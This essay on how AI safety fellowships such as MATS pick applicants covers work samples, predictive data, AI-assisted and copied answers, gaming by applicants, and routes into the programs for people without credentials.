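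MATS already asks Residency applicants for a work sample, which can be a paper, a code repository or a policy analysis. Applicants for the two-year Anchor track also describe their strongest evidence that they can take charge of an open-ended problem. If someone's best work is confidential or was done by a team, a referee can vouch for their part in it. This helps professionals from companies and governments, who often can't share their work.

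Some evidence suggests that past work predicts future work. In MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, reviewers' scores for publication record contributed more than any other feature to predicting which fellows in cohorts 8.0 and 9.0 would publish afterward. That is a narrow result from 108 fellows, and it partly shows that people who publish keep publishing. Among physicians who also train as scientists, however, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues found that application data, even combined with publications during the PhD, didn't predict which graduates of two programs would end up in research-oriented workplaces.

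No question is likely to make applications predict performance very accurately. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared three cohorts' applications with their later ratings and concluded that a form can at most identify people who are unlikely to succeed. It called precise ranking within the top fifth "largely guesswork", because so much depends on the project and the mentor.

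Written answers are also easy to polish. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that a detection tool flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%) as AI-written. It flagged about half of all answers to questions on technical governance. Such tools make mistakes, especially with people who use AI only to correct their English. Streams ranked 5.1% of the applicants whose reasoning about AI risks the tool flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose reasoning it judged human-written, but MATS can't tell whether reviewers disliked AI-written text or the answers were worse.

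Applicants can also reuse a good answer. According to yeedrag, most fellowships ask similar questions, so much of the work after MATS was copying and pasting. This saves time, but several selectors may be reading the same well-rehearsed account.

A work sample is harder to fake than a description, and a short conversation about the sample is harder still. One interviewer, from Google DeepMind, asked yeedrag about a research proposal in yeedrag's application that they hadn't thought about for some time. They considered their performance a blunder, though another Google DeepMind researcher accepted them. Someone who had bought the idea or got it from a language model would probably have struggled more. But a program can't hold 2,000 such conversations, so it would have to save them for applicants who pass an earlier stage.

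### How applicants adapt

When selectors reward a kind of evidence, some people will try to produce it without having the ability it is meant to show. *AI safety undervalues founders*, a late-2025 essay, suggested that if outreach attracted many weak candidates, ARENA and MATS could keep them out with high standards. In a comment on the essay, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the forum LessWrong, went further. He argued that people who feel unfairly excluded become adversaries of the selection process and make every source of evidence about talent less reliable, and that the most determined may try to make the field's judgment worse so that they can get in. He compared this to the pressure on elite universities to lower admission standards and inflate grades.

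One of MATS's leaders answered that they hadn't felt much pressure from rejected applicants, although it might come with time, and pointed to MATS's falling acceptance rate. Habryka thought this missed the point, because a famous program with many applicants for each place is where he would expect people to game the process. He is right that a low acceptance rate doesn't rule out gaming. But he offered no direct evidence that rejected applicants are organizing against selectors, and a program can have a serious gaming problem even if they aren't.

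A small amount of gaming can make a completed program much less informative. In the example, 36% of the fellows are strong. If coaching and AI tools doubled the pass rate of weaker applicants but didn't change that of strong applicants, the share of strong fellows would fall to 22%.

MATS tests applicants' research taste by giving them a fictional scenario and asking them to decide what to investigate. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that graders marked 24 of 393 people as having cheated with AI. These 24 averaged 64.2 points, while the 55 people in the top grade averaged 64.4. Streams ranked only three of the 24, compared with 26 of the 55, so catching cheaters largely removed their advantage. Anyone who cheated without getting caught would probably be among the 55.

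A written question is the easiest of the four proposals to game, because an applicant can get help with it in private. A work trial is probably the hardest, since a participant has to do the work for weeks in front of someone. Evaluations and letters put pressure on the people who write them. Fellows will ask for better scores, and a program that wants its near misses to do well has a reason to praise them.

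Honest people also adapt to what selectors reward. A MATS mentor in the same discussion observed that even when mentors want fellows to think carefully, fellows' careers benefit most from projects with visible results. For their latest cohort, the mentor had chosen people who seemed happy to spend the whole program thinking. Asking what someone built or published would put such people at a disadvantage, unless selectors also accepted a good account of an idea that failed.

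### Routes for people without credentials

Programs can also judge applicants who have no credentials. Nanda asks applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on a research problem of their choice and to write up what they learned. They can use language models, since researchers do. Both professors and newcomers have got in this way. The task is demanding, but Nanda designed it to be useful practice even for people he rejects.

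Essays can serve the same purpose. The mathematician in *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience* had a low coding score and no AI safety work to show, and thought a detailed research proposal was the main reason OpenAI's team invited them to interview. They spent 20 to 25 hours writing for nine streams. References are a more common obstacle for newcomers. MATS and Astra each required two when yeedrag applied, while SPAR, LASR Labs and two other programs asked for none. ERA asked for them only after the first round, so most applicants didn't need to contact a referee.

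MATS says it looks for "talent that traditional pipelines might overlook", and its taste test might help it find good people whose experience looks thin. Scores on the test were almost unrelated to the central score based on people's applications (a correlation of 0.03), yet the two predicted rankings about equally well. However, MATS has given the test only to people who had already passed the earlier stages, and nobody knows yet whether it predicts research performance.

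Keeping such routes open takes up mentors' attention. In Summer 2026, another 118 applicants reached mentors because a language model had matched them with particular streams. According to MATS, streams ranked 13 of them (11%), compared with 19% of all empirical applicants at that stage. But the fair comparison is with the people who would otherwise have taken their places, and streams ranked none of the 14 regular entrants with the lowest central scores.

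A program may also lose some strong fellows. Suppose the fellowship in the example reserves ten of its 112 places for people its normal review rejected, and chooses them with the work test that the employer in the earlier example gave to outsiders. About 27% of those who pass would be strong, compared with 36% of the usual fellows, so the ten places would go to roughly three strong people instead of four. The loss would be smaller if those places came from the ten least convincing regular admissions. Marking the tests of all 888 rejected applicants would take 222 hours at 15 minutes each, and a program with a small staff may find those hours harder to spare than one strong fellow.
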